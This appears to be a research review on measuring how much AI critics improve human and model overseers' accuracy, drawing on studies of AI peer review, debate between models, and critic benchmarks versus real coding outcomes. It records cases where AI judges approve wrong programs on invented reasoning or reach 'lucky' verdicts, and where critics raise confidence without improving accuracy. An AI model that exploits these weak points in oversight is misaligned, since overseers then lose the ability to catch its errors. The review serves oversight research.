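In a 2026 pilot, AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, gave papers an AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 46.6% of the reviewers and committee members who answered a survey agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, while 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Among the papers' authors, 34.4% agreed that it raised important points the human reviews had left out, and 37.6% disagreed. These are opinions about the reviews, and respondents could have mistaken a convincing false objection for a valid one.

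In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists checked the individual points in reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. They judged 92.3% of the points by the top-rated human reviewers to be correct. The three AI reviewers scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower on correctness but raised more significant issues. GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated humans on the share of points that were correct, highly significant and well supported. Whether that makes it a better assistant depends on how easily an editor or author can recognise the points that are wrong.

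AI and human reviewers also concentrate on different subjects. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, humans wrote 80% of the comments about novelty or the paper as a whole, whereas AI reviewers commented more on surface details, claims, experiments and formal mathematics. The two could plausibly complement each other, but comments on different subjects aren't necessarily correct.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on how people use AI help. People saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to a question, each with a brief explanation. On the questions where the model was least confident, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%.

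The gain was 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant. The model's accuracy was 37.7%, so about two thirds of the total gain therefore came from questions it had answered correctly. With its help, people did barely better than the model alone. They also had few opportunities to correct it, because the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the items in the full comparison.

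GPT-5-mini suggested answers rather than criticising someone's work, so a critic might produce a different pattern. Still, the result shows why studies that find AI assistance makes people more accurate should also compare the assisted person with the AI alone. If the two are equally accurate, the person may be copying the AI.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

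In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people were asked difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Participants knew the model was usually, but not always, right. Before talking to it, half of them read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. A benchmark that scored a critic only on its overall effect would not show this improvement, which may be what an overseer most needs.

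In the second study, people researched GPT-4's long answers online, and one group also had the model's advice on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers afterward, even when the answers were wrong. A critic that tells people what to check may therefore raise their confidence without improving their accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from an earlier experiment, in which people with a model's help had beaten both the model and unaided people. They found that the participants' own knowledge had probably contributed to this result. People could do well by answering the questions they knew and leaving the rest to the model, without finding a flaw in its reasoning. This strategy helps less as models become able to answer more of the questions that people can, so an uplift measured in 2022 may not apply to a current model.

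*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned randomised pilot that would separate some of these effects for one source of feedback. The participants are 50 students who review research. Each student first commits to an unaided review. Some then receive AI feedback, while the others continue alone for the same time. The researchers plan to count the major problems students find, the mistaken concerns they raise and the judgements they change for the worse. Because the first review is fixed, the researchers can tell which problems the student had not already found. Repeating the experiment with many critics would give an uplift for each one, which could then be correlated with benchmark scores.

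### When the overseer is a model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes closer to the required test, but its overseers are language models. In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote a solution, the same kind of model criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids. The researchers scored verdicts by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying correct and incorrect solutions.

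In three of the five pairings, critics raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over a baseline in which the solution's author defended it unopposed. The 7-point gain comes from a rerun with simpler instructions for the judge. In the other two pairings, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

A different comparison in the study is closer to uplift as defined here. The judge saw either the solution alone or the solution with the critic's first assessment. The last column of the table gives the published gains, and the other scores are either published or calculated from published error rates:

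| Critic and judge | Critic's own score | Judge's score alone | Difference | Judge's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 86 | 66 | +20 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 90 | 74 | +16 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 74 | 62 | +12 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 73 | 79 | −6 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 74 | 73 | +1 | +2.3 |

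Three of the critics had nearly the same score, 73 or 74, but one raised its judge's score by 14 points and the other two made almost no difference. A critic's score alone was therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, much worse than the gap between its score and the judge's. This partly supports using verdict accuracy to measure critics, provided that people compare it with the accuracy of the overseer who will use the critic.

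The last two columns match closely partly because both subtract the judge's unaided score. The researchers also measured the critics' scores and the gains on the same problems. A benchmark would have to predict gains on new work, which is harder.

The uplift from a critic also depends on the overseer and the overseer's instructions. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the gain from the same critic fell from 18.5 points to 4.6. The stronger judge did much better alone, but the two judges were about equally accurate with the critic's help. Giving the original judge simpler instructions also improved its unaided score and cut the gain to 10.1 points.

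The judge needed a more accurate critic, but it also had to do its own checking. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. In the other two pairings, the rate fell when a critic was present, from 67–82% to 16–31% for the gpt-oss judge and from 61–67% to 25–53% for the smallest Qwen judge.

In one programming problem, a program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. For three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program accepted totals as low as 3. Without the critic, the judge tried the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, and approved the program. With the critic's argument about the minimum, the judge worked through a new case with three nodes and correctly rejected the program.

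In the other case, a program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic identified this input but was wrong about what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge cited a special rule for 0 that the program didn't have, and approved the program with 99% confidence. A benchmark would credit the critic with correctly rejecting the program, even though the critique didn't help the overseer.

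Critiques can also fail to influence a model that is solving a problem. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compared ways of organising groups of models to solve hard mathematics problems. The set-up with the more precise reviewer changed its next answer far less often after a useful critique, so it repaired fewer mistakes. In the example of X and Y, this would mean an acceptance rate much lower than 90%.

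Uplift also has a weakness if it counts only verdicts, because an overseer, like a critic, can evidently be right for poor reasons. A reviewing model labelled 30% to 75% of the smallest Qwen judge's correct rejections as "lucky", depending on the format, because the judge hadn't done the work that would justify them. Nobody checked these labels by hand, and they include verdicts that the judge reached without a critic. Still, a study of uplift should examine the overseer's reasons as well as its verdicts.

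The researchers tested only five pairings, so they call their explanation a hypothesis. They can't fully separate the effect of the gap between critic and judge from the effects of other differences in ability. In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic had no advantage and the judge did little checking, so the results don't show whether either condition alone would be enough to make a pairing fail. The tasks also had answers that a program could check.

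People may respond to critics quite differently than models do. A model can trace through a program each time it gets an objection, while a person may be tired, short of time or reluctant to contradict a confident machine. People can also run code and look things up, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors could. The prediction that the critic's advantage over the overseer matters is worth testing on people, but the study doesn't estimate how large the effect would be for them.

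### From benchmark tasks to real work

A critic that helps people judge benchmark items may help them less with their own work. *Tampered ML* (2026) asks models to choose the sounder of two research proposals that differ by one planted flaw, and describes the resulting accuracies as "optimistic estimates" of reliability in real oversight. A real proposal may have several interacting weaknesses, and it doesn't come with a sound version for comparison.

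Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, compared results on coding benchmark tasks with outcomes in real use. Their critic reads a record of a coding agent's work and predicts whether it succeeded, but doesn't write a critique. They used two signs of success in real use: whether the project merged the proposed change, and code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final merged version.

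The critic's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. A critic trained only on benchmark-style tasks did no better than chance, scoring 0.48 for merged code and 0.45 for code survival. Critics whose training included real-world data scored 0.64 to 0.69 in the paper's main comparison, but other versions trained with such data scored only 0.51 to 0.58.

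This experiment tests whether training transfers to real work, not whether a critique benchmark is valid, and a benchmark could be a poor source of training data but still rank critics correctly. The critic without real-world data also had only about 4,200 benchmark attempts to learn from, while the others had roughly 150,000 pieces of real work in addition. It did badly on benchmark tasks too. When it chose among eight attempts at problems from SWE-bench, a set of real programming issues, it picked a successful one 45.6% of the time, while a random choice would have succeeded 57.9%. Its failure on real work therefore can't be due only to the difference between benchmarks and real use.

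The same results include a small comparison closer to a test of validity. Wang and colleagues trained four versions of the critic on code survival and tested each on SWE-bench and real work. The version with the highest AUC on SWE-bench, 0.66, scored 0.54 on code survival. The other three all scored 0.62 on SWE-bench, but their code survival scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.69.

Among these four, SWE-bench scores did not predict performance on real work. But all four are versions of one small model, and their scores are too close for their ranking to mean much. Code survival is also an imperfect proxy for an overseer's accuracy, because faulty code can survive when nobody notices the fault.
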